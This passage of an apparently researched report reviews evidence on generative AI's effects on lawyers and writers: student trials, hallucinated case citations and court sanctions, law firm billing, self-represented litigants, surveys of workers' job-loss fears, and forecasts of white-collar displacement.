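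Later models improved the writing as well as the speed. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), 127 students from two law schools did six assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI. The o1-preview model works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI is a legal research tool that bases its answers on what it finds in a database of law. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), o1-preview raised quality by about 10% to 28% on four assignments and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%. Students finished five assignments faster, saving 12% to 28% of their time with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI.

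The working paper reported productivity gains of 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI, and the published version gives 50% to 130% for the two together. The highest figures are hard to reconcile with the time savings. If productivity means quality per hour, work that is 28% better and takes 28% less time is a gain of 78%. An average of individual students' gains can be higher because a few very fast students raise it. The time savings are a safer guide to what a firm could expect.

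Neither tool improved the only contract in the trial, a non-disclosure agreement, although AI had helped most with contracts in 2023. The evidence therefore conflicts on contracts, which are probably the documents companies most want to automate. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the research, and the makers of both tools gave the students free access.

Giving lawyers access to a language model may do nothing without training. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam that asked them to spot the legal issues in a set of facts. One group had no AI, one could choose to use a language model, and one had the same choice after about ten minutes of training. Only 26% of the untrained group used the model, and that group did no better than the one without AI. In the trained group, 41% used it, and grades were 0.27 points higher than in the untrained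 group, roughly a third of a letter grade. Law firms that buy licences but offer no training may see similar results, which would fit the 2.6% of working hours that Danish legal professionals reported saving.

### Does AI make junior lawyers worse?

Many partners worry that junior lawyers who let a model summarize the law for them will not understand it. Nicholas Bednar, Schwarcz and two other Minnesota law professors tested this in late 2025 with about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the experiment's four stages. Its author is a consultant who commented on a draft of the professors' paper.

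| Stage | Time allowed | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's case | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

The researchers preregistered a prediction that the first group would do worse at the third stage, once they lost the AI, but the opposite happened. The first group's summaries were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and their memos were better too. In the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the advantage disappears after accounting for the quality of the summaries, and concludes that AI helped the students understand the rule.

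Another possible explanation is that the first group simply had better notes, since students still had their summaries while they wrote the memo. The questions at the second stage are a better test of what students had taken in, and early use of AI did no harm there. That is reassuring, but it does not show that AI makes better lawyers.

At the last stage, students often improved weak memos and made strong ones worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with twenty minutes left let Gemini blur careful wording. Chance may also explain some of the pattern, because a very high grade probably reflects some luck with the grader, so the next grade tends to be lower whatever the student does. Every student used AI at this stage, so there is no comparison group that revised without it.

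Schwarcz acknowledges that the trial, which lasted about three hours, can't show how years of use would affect a lawyer. There is still reason to worry, because in the study of patent lawyers mentioned earlier, a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of seniors but not juniors.

### What the trials leave open

Law students are easy to recruit for trials, but they start from a blank page more often than practising lawyers do. A lawyer who needs a lease usually adapts the last one her firm wrote, so a model can save her less time. She may also catch its mistakes faster. The trials also didn't include clients who changed their minds partway through the work.

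All the models in the trials are out of date. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) collects more recent test results. The best score on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026. On a harder test from Harvey, a legal AI company, models must complete a whole piece of legal work and meet every requirement. The best model did so on about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October.

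Yet in a separate run of Harvey's test, a model met about 83% of the requirements. The two results are compatible because errors add up. If a model had an independent 83% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, it would meet all ten only about 16% of the time. Such a draft is valuable to a lawyer, who can see what is missing and add it, but much riskier for a client who can't tell which part is wrong. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, an AI company that publishes some of the other legal tests they cite, but the Harvey results don't depend on those tests.

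### Why models invent cases

A legal citation follows a strict pattern of two names, a volume, a series of reports, a page and a year. A model that writes without looking up cases can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that never existed, along with a plausible quotation from it.

Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the problem. The software searches a database of real cases and statutes for passages related to the lawyer's question, then gives those passages to the model with instructions to answer from them, usually with links. The model can copy a citation from the passages instead of generating one from its training, and the lawyer can click the link to check it.

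Even so, the search may find the wrong passages, or the model may misread the right ones, cite a decision that a higher court has since overturned, or fill a gap from memory. In the trial with 127 students, assignments done with Vincent AI contained three hallucinations and those done with o1-preview contained eleven, or roughly 1% and 4% of assignments if the students split the work evenly. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that students with no AI made about as many such errors as those with Vincent AI.

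Error rates are much higher when researchers test the tools without a person checking. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). An early version of the study, *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, describes a tool that was asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but the tool explained her dissent with reasons that concerned imports of copyrighted works.

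*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of retrieval by public defenders in New Jersey, who represent people too poor to pay a lawyer. Experienced defenders asked 100 questions of NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. It had a small set of relevant briefs to work from, and 66% of its answers had problems. Some cited things that didn't exist or misdescribed the sources, some missed a subtle legal point, and others were incomplete, long-winded or off the subject. The 66% is higher than the hallucination rate because it includes answers that were merely unhelpful.

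The defenders' office built a tool that searches 2,896 of its own past briefs and shows defenders the passages it finds. It decided against a tool that writes answers, and uses a model only to summarise the passages. Of the passages they rated, defenders judged about two-thirds relevant. An invented case can harm a client much more than an irrelevant passage, which takes a defender a few seconds to dismiss.

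Models that point to their evidence can also make checking faster. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection cases in which the debtor had not responded. Those with an assistant that highlighted the lines in the file behind each recommendation were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. However, the case files averaged about 55 pages, and checking a claim against a file that size is far easier than checking it against all of American law.

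### False citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material in filings. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, according to a count by the legal data company Vaquill (2026), an increase of about five a day. Of the October total, 1,492 were in the United States, where people without lawyers accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The number involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

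The list shows that the problem is growing, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers use AI for their filings or how many false citations go unnoticed. Federal courts alone had about 205,000 civil cases in fiscal year 2025 in which every party had a lawyer, again excluding prisoners' cases. Even if all 361 cases in 2026 had been federal, they would be less than 0.2% of that number.

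Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Other entries record only a warning. Judges have punished lawyers more severely for covering up the mistake than for making it.

| Case | What the lawyers did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Cited at least six invented decisions, then handed in fake copies of them | $5,000 |
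| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Kept quiet about the false cases and blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, of which 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025) | Deleted the false cases but left in the legal claims that rested on them | About $110,000, the largest in Vaquill's count |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Was slow to accept responsibility | $2,500 |
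| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Filed a correction that did not mention AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

False AI citations can hurt the client more than the lawyer. A federal judge in New York ended a case over them and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. But Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations because they were right about the law.

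### What slows substitution

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for everything in it. In one Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief citing authorities that AI had invented, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge fined two of them but not the third, the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute. Under the American Bar Association's guidance, managing lawyers must also set clear policies on AI.

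The duty to check filings is hardest for offices with little money. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that the New York courts, in their rules on AI, tell legal aid programmes to track their own error rates. A large firm can hire someone to do this, but a legal aid lawyer has to find the time between clients.

Confidentiality concerns also limit lawyers' use of AI. Case details that a lawyer types into a commercial chatbot may lose the legal protection that keeps conversations with clients secret, so the other side could demand to see them. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), public defenders said that this risk held them back from using AI, along with cost, office habits and poor tools. Corporate clients often restrict AI too. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a client allows AI on a matter only if the benefit outweighs a risk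 that grows with the sum at stake. If AI would save a client $5,000 and she thinks it puts 1% of the matter's value at risk, she would allow it on anything worth up to $500,000 and forbid it on a billion-dollar merger. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether clients with the most at stake are the most restrictive, though it seems likely.

In the United States, people generally need a licence to draft legal documents for others as a business or to represent them in court. This stops an AI company from simply opening a law firm, but people can still draft their own contracts and file their own lawsuits. Licensing therefore protects lawyers much better from rival sellers than from customers who do the work themselves.

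Hourly billing gives law firms a reason to adopt AI slowly. If a lawyer who charges $600 an hour takes ten hours over a complaint, and AI saves 24% of that time, as it did in the 2023 trial, the bill falls from $6,000 to $4,560. To earn the same from that complaint, the firm would have to charge about $790 an hour or agree on a fixed fee. It can fill the saved hours only if it has other work. Law firms' technology spending rose by 9.7% in 2025, but they still charge by the hour, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026).

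Competition could weaken this restraint on AI use. Zhang and colleagues compared 41 large firms using a survey that asked junior lawyers how far their firm had adopted AI. Firms in the top tier for adoption earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, while those in the bottom tier earned $1.61 million. This pattern is consistent with cheaper firms using AI to win work from expensive ones, but the sample is small and the survey measures opinions.

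### Law firms' hours, pay and staff

Law firms billed more hours in 2025, whereas they would have billed fewer if AI were replacing lawyers' drafting on a large scale. Among 50 of the 100 highest-earning American firms, hours rose by 0.1%, while hourly rates across the top 100 rose by about 9%. Hours at large firms generally rose by 1.9%, and growth at midsize firms was about 5% in the second half of the year. On Upwork, contract law also gained share while content writing lost it.

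Average rates at the top can rise even if firms do not charge more for the same work. Suppose a firm bills 60 hours of difficult work at $1,000 and 40 hours of routine work at $600, an average of $840. If clients move half the routine work to a cheaper firm, the average rises to $900, although no price has changed. Zhang and colleagues think something like this is happening because companies are moving routine matters to cheaper firms. Companies began doing this well before language models, so AI may be speeding up an old trend or have little to do with it.

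The pattern across types of law doesn't point to AI either. By 2025, hours on tax, bankruptcy and patents had fallen 4% to 15% below their 2019 level, while hours on corporate work and litigation had grown. Much of that gap had opened by 2022, so models' relative strength in patent and tax work is at most a partial explanation.

The law firm job cuts that have reached the news mostly concern staff other than lawyers. *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff* (Winter, 2026) reports that the firm said in July 2026 it would cut 10% of its support staff, after similar cuts at Clifford Chance, Baker McKenzie and BCLP. Support staff work in areas such as marketing, billing and IT. AI may well do some of that work, but the cuts are poor evidence about legal drafting. An announcement that did blame AI would also be as hard to trust as McClatchy's denial that AI drove its cuts.

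Evidence about new graduates is thin and mixed. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports cuts in junior lawyers and notes that one firm, Cooley, was trying to fill 14 technology posts. But Ropes & Gray gives its juniors 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to learn AI, which suggests that it still expects to need them (LawFuel, *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI*, 2026). AI companies are also recruiting lawyers, but they took only 46 from the 200 highest-earning firms in the first half of 2026 (LawFuel, *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour*, 2026).

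Total employment has held up so far. Excluding partners, law firms employed about 4% more lawyers in 2024 than the 2010–2019 trend would predict. Paralegals may be more vulnerable because they prepare documents but don't sign them, but official counts of paralegals are too broad to show AI's effect.

### Companies that draft for themselves

A company can also cut out the law firm by giving the drafting to its own lawyers. Zhang and colleagues work out when this pays. If a firm charges *p* per contract, and the company's own staff would cost *c* per contract plus a fixed sum *F* each year, the company should do the work itself when it needs at least

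*q* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

contracts a year. Suppose a law firm charges $2,000, and the company's costs would be $400 a contract and $240,000 a year. The threshold is 150 contracts. If AI cuts the company's costs to $200 and $180,000, it falls to 100, and more companies will bring the work in-house. But the law firm can use AI as well. If it drops its price to $1,200, the threshold rises to 180, and the company is better off outside than before AI came along.

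So far the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out, or neither has been large. The share of American lawyers in private employment who work outside law firms rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, and was 29.0% in 2024. Industries that use more AI have not hired more in-house lawyers.

The count of lawyers can miss a real shift, though. If a company's three lawyers use a model to draft the supplier contracts that used to go to a law firm, the firm loses the work but the company still has three lawyers. The data also end in 2024, when models were far less able to complete legal work. AT&T is already cutting its list of outside firms, according to LawFuel, but it could be sending the same work to fewer firms.

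### People without lawyers

The number of federal civil cases involving someone without a lawyer, excluding prisoners' cases, rose 86%, from 22,234 in the 2022 fiscal year to 41,377 in 2025. Cases in which everyone had a lawyer rose 21%. The share of cases involving self-representation had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades before reaching 16.8%.

Zhang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare these cases with prisoners' cases in the same 89 court districts. Prisoners mostly represent themselves and have little access to chatbots. By 2025, the share of self-represented cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend.

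The differences between kinds of cases are consistent with an effect of AI. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 26% of civil rights cases before ChatGPT and 38% in 2025. These cases require a written complaint that states what happened and which law the defendant broke. In California's small-claims courts, where the form is one page long and lawyers may not appear, there was no rise.

The case is weaker because prisoners already represent themselves about 90% of the time, so anything that made self-representation more common everywhere would barely show up in their figures, though the result holds up with a measure that allows for this. The timing is a bigger problem. The estimated effect was only 0.3 points in 2023 and 1.5 in 2024, so most of it appeared in 2025. Use of ChatGPT grew quickly that year, but anything else that brought people to court without a lawyer in 2025 would produce the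 same pattern. The study did not check whether chatbots wrote the complaints, although the 885 American entries for self-represented people on Charlotin's list show that some people without lawyers did use one.

Lawyers lose work to people who handle their own cases with a chatbot only if those people would otherwise have hired a lawyer. An example based on the model by Zhang and colleagues shows who would. Suppose a lawyer costs $6,500 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone wins 30% of the time and spends effort worth $3,500, which a chatbot halves.

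| Claim | Expected gain with a lawyer | Alone, before AI | Alone, with a chatbot | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −$500 | −$500 | $1,250 | Sues alone instead of giving up |
| $13,000 | $1,300 | $400 | $2,150 | Does without the lawyer |
| $30,000 | $11,500 | $5,500 | $7,250 | Still hires the lawyer |

A lawyer loses a client only in the case of the middle claim. The first claim is a new case, and if the other side is a company, it will need a lawyer to respond, because companies can't represent themselves in federal court. Household spending on legal services suggests that lawyers have lost few clients overall. After inflation, it was about 12% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, but it was already 9% above in 2022, so AI can't explain much of the increase. Sole practitioners who handle small claims could still be losing clients without it showing in the national total.

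People who file lawsuits without a lawyer don't necessarily do well. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often. A chatbot makes it cheaper to start a lawsuit, but the filer still has to answer the other side's lawyer.

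## Do workers fear more than has happened?

On average, American workers estimate a 20% chance of losing their own job to generative AI within two years. The record so far doesn't support a figure that high, since job ads and layoffs in exposed occupations show no clear effect of AI. Freelance writers and translators have better grounds for worry, because many have already lost work or income. This usually happens when clients pay less or stop hiring them, which a question about losing one's job hardly covers.

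### What American workers expect

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. Respondents estimated the chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among the others.

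Those averages depend heavily on a minority of very worried workers. Among workers who don't use AI in their jobs, 53% put their risk below 5%. Among those who do, 40% put it below 5% and 10% put it above 50%.

Only the last round, in March 2026, put the question to people who don't use AI at work, so the survey can't show whether fear across the whole workforce is rising or falling. The survey also ended early for anyone who had never heard of generative AI. They presumably worry about it less, so the true average for all workers may be somewhat under 20%.

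### Why people who use AI to write worry less

Hartley and colleagues find that fear is 3.2 percentage points higher among workers who use AI ten more hours a week, even when comparing people of similar age and education in the same broad kind of occupation. They think people learn what AI can do by using it. The link could also run the other way, if workers who already feel threatened use AI more to keep up.

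People who use AI for writing tend to be less fearful than other users. Hartley and colleagues split AI users into a more fearful half and a less fearful half, and found that 48.5% of the less fearful used it for writing, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful. The pattern reversed for programming, which 12.8% of the less fearful and 16.9% of the more fearful used AI for. The paper's explanation is that people who draft with AI see it speed up their own work, while programmers see it do the main part of their job.

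That should reassure a manager who uses ChatGPT for emails, but not a copywriter. Most people who tick "writing" on a list of 35 tasks do something else for a living. Writing is a copywriter's main task, so by the same reasoning she should feel more like the programmer.

The survey reached too few people in writing occupations to test this. Lawyers and judicial clerks who use AI put their risk at 10.9%, about half the national average, and marketing agents put theirs at 38.4%, but the first figure comes from at most 69 people and the second from at most 14. The published list of occupations that use AI most for writing leaves out any with fewer than ten respondents, and writers, editors and reporters are not on it.

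### What happened to job ads and layoffs

To compare these fears with events, Hartley and colleagues used a form of difference-in-differences in which every occupation is affected to some degree. Their equation is roughly

*y* = occupation average + month average + *b* × (exposure × after)

where *y* is an outcome, such as the number of job ads, and *after* is 0 before December 2022 and 1 from then on. If ads fell more in highly exposed occupations once ChatGPT was out, *b* would be negative. Exposure here is the beta score of Eloundou and colleagues. To make *b* easier to read, the researchers also converted exposure into predicted adoption, the share of an occupation's workers they would expect to use AI given its score.

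Where predicted adoption was 10 points higher, there were 2.7% fewer job ads, and the monthly rate of moving from work into unemployment was 0.14 points higher, on a base of about 1.1%. Both results could be due to chance. The estimates rule out a fall in ads of more than about 8% and a rise in the monthly rate of more than about 0.37 points.

One version of the analysis did find an effect. With Massenkoff and McCrory's observed-exposure scores, which draw on how people use Claude, job ads fell by 11% for every ten points of predicted adoption, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because firms that need to cut costs may push their staff to use AI, in which case use would be highest where hiring was already weak. That objection is fair, but they also conclude that their null results hold with this alternative measure, which is not true for job ads.

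The null result on layoffs is also weak evidence against a substantial effect. The estimates allow for a rise of up to 0.37 points in the monthly rate of moves into unemployment, which over two years would add nearly nine such moves for every 100 workers. Workers in the more exposed half of occupations put their risk at 21%, only five points above the 16% reported by those in the less exposed half. If the two halves differ by about ten points in predicted adoption, the data can't rule out that this extra fear is justified.

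A cruder check is stronger evidence against the 20% figure. A 20% risk over two years is about 0.9% a month. If people were losing jobs to AI at that rate and most became unemployed, the share of workers entering unemployment each month would rise from about 1.1% to nearly 2%. Nothing like that has happened. The unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026 (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*).

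The data can't completely refute the fear, because workers surveyed in March 2026 were talking about the period up to March 2028, while the study's job ads stop in February 2025 and the layoff data in late 2025. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing losses or misreading their own experience with AI.

The figures are also poor at detecting losses among writers. The study sorts workers into 85 broad groups, and reporters, editors and copywriters share one with translators and public relations specialists. If freelancers do a tenth of the work in such a group and lose a quarter of their work, the group loses 2.5%, which is much too small for the study to distinguish from zero. Layoff data miss freelancers' losses unless they lose all their work, since a copywriter who has lost half her clients still counts as employed.

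### One year against two

Hartley and colleagues note that the fear of losing a job to AI rivals workers' fear of losing a job for any reason. For the second figure they use a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which workers in 2024 put their risk at 13%. But that survey asks about the next 12 months, and the AI question covers two years. If a worker's yearly risk is *p* and stays the same, her risk over two years is

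1 − (1 − *p*)²

because she has to keep her job through both years to avoid losing it. At 13% a year, that comes to 1 − 0.87², or about 24%.

| Yearly risk of losing a job for any reason | Risk over two years | AI fear of 20% as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (what workers expected in 2024) | 24% | 82% |
| 13.8% (what they expected in August 2026) | 26% | 78% |
| 16% (how many actually lost one in a year) | 29% | 68% |

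The August figure is from the New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026), and the 16% is from a government survey that Hartley and colleagues cite. Hartley and colleagues are inconsistent about the benchmark. Elsewhere in the paper they put workers' expected yearly risk at 16% to 18%, but their conclusion says the 20% slightly exceeds the actual two-year rate of job loss from all causes. At their figure of 16% a year, the two-year rate would be about 29%.

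The risk workers fear from AI doesn't exceed the usual risk of losing a job, but it would account for most of it. If the risk from AI were independent of other risks, a worker with a 20% risk from AI and a 24% risk overall would have only about a 5% chance over two years of losing her job for all other reasons combined, including bankruptcy, a bad boss and a recession, which is hard to believe.

The most likely explanation is that the two surveys get different answers because they question different people, and because a question that names AI probably makes people think harder about AI than a general question about job loss does. The New York Fed's figures are consistent with this. If workers had come to see AI as a large new risk, their expected risk of losing a job for any reason should have climbed, but it was 13% in 2024 and 13.8% in August 2026. Derby reports that it rose in October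 but was still relatively low.

Americans are much more pessimistic about the economy than about their own jobs. In the August survey, they put the chance that unemployment would be higher in a year at 44.4%, the highest reading since April 2020. Derby reports that October's reading was also the highest since April 2020. Inflation and war may explain much of this pessimism, and the survey doesn't measure how much of it people attribute to AI.

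### What writers report

*A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) surveyed 1,190 writing professionals and 291 fiction authors for Gotham Ghostwriters, a ghostwriting agency. Among the 806 who freelance or work at very small agencies, 45% said AI had reduced demand for their work and 6% said it had increased it. For income, the figures were 40% and 7%.

Writers at larger organisations had seen much less. Only 10% said their employer had laid off writers because it expected AI to make the rest more productive, and another 17% didn't know. Yet 73% of writers at these organisations expected fewer opportunities for writers in five years, the same share as among freelancers. The share was 77% among journalists and 59% among technical writers.

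Word of mouth may be part of the reason. In the same survey, 43% of writing professionals said they personally knew a writer who had lost a job to AI. A small number of layoffs could produce that figure, because thirty people in the business may all know the same dismissed writer.

The heaviest AI users in Bernoff's survey were the least pessimistic, the reverse of what Hartley and colleagues found. Of those who use AI daily and for many tasks, 51% expected fewer opportunities, against 82% of non-users. However, one survey asked about a person's own job and the other about a profession. Writers also mostly chose whether to use AI, so those who found it useful will be over-represented among the heavy users. The heavy users had a median income of $120,100, compared with $73,400 for non-users, and people with plenty of work have less to fear. Even so, 35% of the heavy users who freelance had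 seen demand fall, and only 21% had seen it rise.

British novelists were more worried about being replaced outright. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes Clementine Collett's survey of 258 published novelists between February and May 2025. In the survey, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, 39% said it had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to reduce their income in future.

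The income losses are easier to believe than the prediction of replacement, partly because many of them didn't come from novels. A novelist can lose a third of her income to chatbots even if no chatbot has written a publishable novel. The median British author earned £7,000 from writing in 2022, and Collett says that most depend on other work, such as freelance copywriting and translation, which is declining. The marketplace studies also found that these kinds of work were shrinking.

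Translators' answers vary widely. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI (European Writers' Council, 2024, *SoA Survey UK*). But in a survey of 114 members of Belgium's translators' federation, turnover fell in 2024 for just over a third, stayed the same for about a third and grew for just under a third (The Brussels Times, 2025, *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*). In early 2026 Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists asked its members about the year ahead, and 42% were pessimistic, while most were neutral or optimistic (Hebblethwaite, 2026, *How Are You Feeling About 2026?*).

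### Who answers these surveys

These surveys of writers can't show how common losses are across the profession, because people with something to complain about are more likely to answer. The Society of Authors has about 12,500 members, and The Bookseller reports 787 respondents. If 200 of 1,000 translators had lost work to AI, and 15% of them answered a survey but only 5% of the others did, 30 who had lost work and 40 who hadn't would answer. The survey would then report that 43% had lost work, when the true share was 20%.

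According to Publishers Weekly, a report by the Society of Authors and other creators' groups found that 86% of British authors said AI had already reduced their earnings, more than twice the share in the Cambridge survey. The groups published the report to argue for regulation. It also says that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had commissions cancelled or redirected. The same shares had lost work in the January 2024 survey, so the report seems to reuse some old answers.

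Bernoff recruited respondents through writers' organisations and newsletters, and more than 100 were members of the American Society of Journalists and Authors, according to ASJA's *AI is Affecting Independent Writers’ Work for Worse*. They were 51 years old on average and had a median income of $91,200, well above the median for American writers and authors. Established writers like these probably have more loyal clients than beginners do, so their losses may understate those of the profession. The survey may also miss the losses of people who have already given up writing, since a professional society can't survey people who have left it.

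The surveys also rely on respondents to judge what AI caused. A freelancer whose client stops replying rarely learns whether the client now uses a chatbot, has found somebody cheaper or has run out of money. Even so, surveys of different kinds of writer in different countries produced similar figures, 39% and 40%, and marketplace data show demand falling over the same years. A large minority of freelance writers have probably lost income to AI, but the exact share is uncertain.

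### Lower pay, duller work and lost credit

Hartley and colleagues asked about losing a job, which leaves out much of what writers worry about. Freelancers can lose a great deal of income without being dismissed. One freelancer Hasan interviewed in Bangladesh, who had moved from graphic design to academic writing, said that "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down". A Queen Mary University of London survey of British creative workers found that freelancers and others without standard contracts face the highest risks, and that only a few employees report improvements.

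Writers who keep their jobs may also enjoy them less. In NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026), a screenwriter said that letting AI do her work would make her "miserable inside". A designer in Hasan's study said that many clients now send her an AI-generated idea, which she then has to redo. In Bernoff's survey, 23% of writing professionals said that managers or clients expected them to produce more in the same time because of AI, and 25% had considered giving up their careers because of the changes it brought. Heavy users of AI were about as likely as non-users to have considered this.

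There is no good measure of whether writing jobs have become duller. It is plausible that they have, because there is evidence that clients now pay writers to correct generated drafts. But the Danish survey found that most people who saved time with AI spent some of it on other tasks, which may be better or worse than drafting.

Novelists' complaints about credit mostly concern things that have already happened. In the Cambridge survey, 59% said they knew that developers had trained language models on their work without permission or payment. Some had found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written. Nobody has measured how many sales such books take from the real authors, and a novelist may be just as angry if they take none. At McClatchy's newspapers, reporters refused to put their names on AI summaries of their articles, although the summaries replaced little of their work.

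### Whose fears match the record

| Group | What they fear or report | What the records show | Is the fear ahead of the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance copywriters and content writers | 45% of freelance writers report less demand | Marketplace writing jobs fell by a fifth to a quarter in the first year | No |
| Freelance translators | 36% of those surveyed in January 2024 had lost work | Marketplace demand fell, but Belgian translators' turnover was mixed | Mostly not |
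| Novelists | 51% expect AI to replace them entirely; 39% have lost income | Side work such as copywriting is shrinking | On replacement, yes; on income, no |
| Journalists | 77% expect fewer opportunities | Jobs are disappearing, but AI's share of the blame is unclear | On decline, no; on AI as the cause, probably |
| Screenwriters | No comparable survey | Jobs fell sharply, mostly because companies made fewer series | On AI as the cause, yes |
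| Lawyers who use AI | 10.9% chance of losing their job to it | Hours billed and employment have grown | Slightly |
| All American workers | 20% chance of losing their job to it | No clear effect on layoffs | Yes |

Journalists' fears are the hardest to compare with what has happened. Their pessimism about jobs is justified, because newspapers are still cutting staff, but language models have rarely taken over the work of the reporters who left. A survey that asked journalists whether AI would replace them would also miss the danger that AI summaries in search engines will draw readers away from their newspapers.

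Screenwriters have good reason to fear for their incomes, but so far chatbots have had little to do with it. Their worry in 2023 about cheap rewrites was still well founded. Few such rewrites have come to light, but this may be because contract rules now guard against them.

This comparison leaves out young people looking for their first job, because the question about losing a job doesn't apply to them. Many of the workers who told Hartley and colleagues that they might be replaced still have their jobs. But if AI caused part of the drop in hiring of young Americans for exposed occupations, graduates who never got an interview are among the people with the best reason to worry.

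## Could the next few years justify more worry than the record so far?

The next few years could justify more worry than the record does, especially for people who write short, separate pieces and for those looking for a first job. Models have improved much since most of the employment data ended. But forecasts of mass unemployment among office workers assume that employers will reorganise much faster than they have so far. Worry can be sensible even if most writers keep their work, because those who lose it bear most of the loss alone.

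### Why the record may understate the risk

Models improve faster than most firms change how they work. The best model's score against human experts on GDPval rose from 48% to 85% in seven months, and a newspaper can take that long to agree on a policy for using AI. The Danish records, which show no effect on jobs, end in December 2024, so they cover employers using models that are now two years old.

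Firms also use much less AI than they could. Kollmeyer reports that in every category of job in OpenAI's study, people use ChatGPT for less than it can do. If a model could do 60% of an agency's drafting and the agency used it for 20%, the agency could triple its use without waiting for a better model. Current models may therefore have effects on jobs that haven't appeared yet.

Pessimists think freelancers lost work first because their work was the easiest to hand over to models, and that staff jobs could follow. Staff jobs are harder to split into separate tasks, but models are getting better at whole assignments, as their rising scores on Harvey's legal test show.

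Employers also tend to cut hiring before they cut staff, so the effect hardly shows in total employment at first. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is making it hard for young people to find work*, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, reported in November 2026 that AI is already squeezing the job market for young people.

The effect of AI on jobs may also change direction. If the elasticity of demand for articles, *e*, is 1.5, as used earlier, writers' hours rise by 41% when AI does half the labour in each article and roughly triple when it does 90%. If AI does all of it, their hours fall to zero. A good record up to 90% would therefore be weak evidence about what happens under full automation.

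### Forecasts for office work

The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In January 2026 he added that AI might create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

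Amodei has since changed his emphasis twice. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people might do ten times as much of the other 10%. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that lasting job loss was a "decent possibility" and might come from the way AI replicates human thinking. Anthropic takes the same view in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) but says it can't tell how much displacement to expect.

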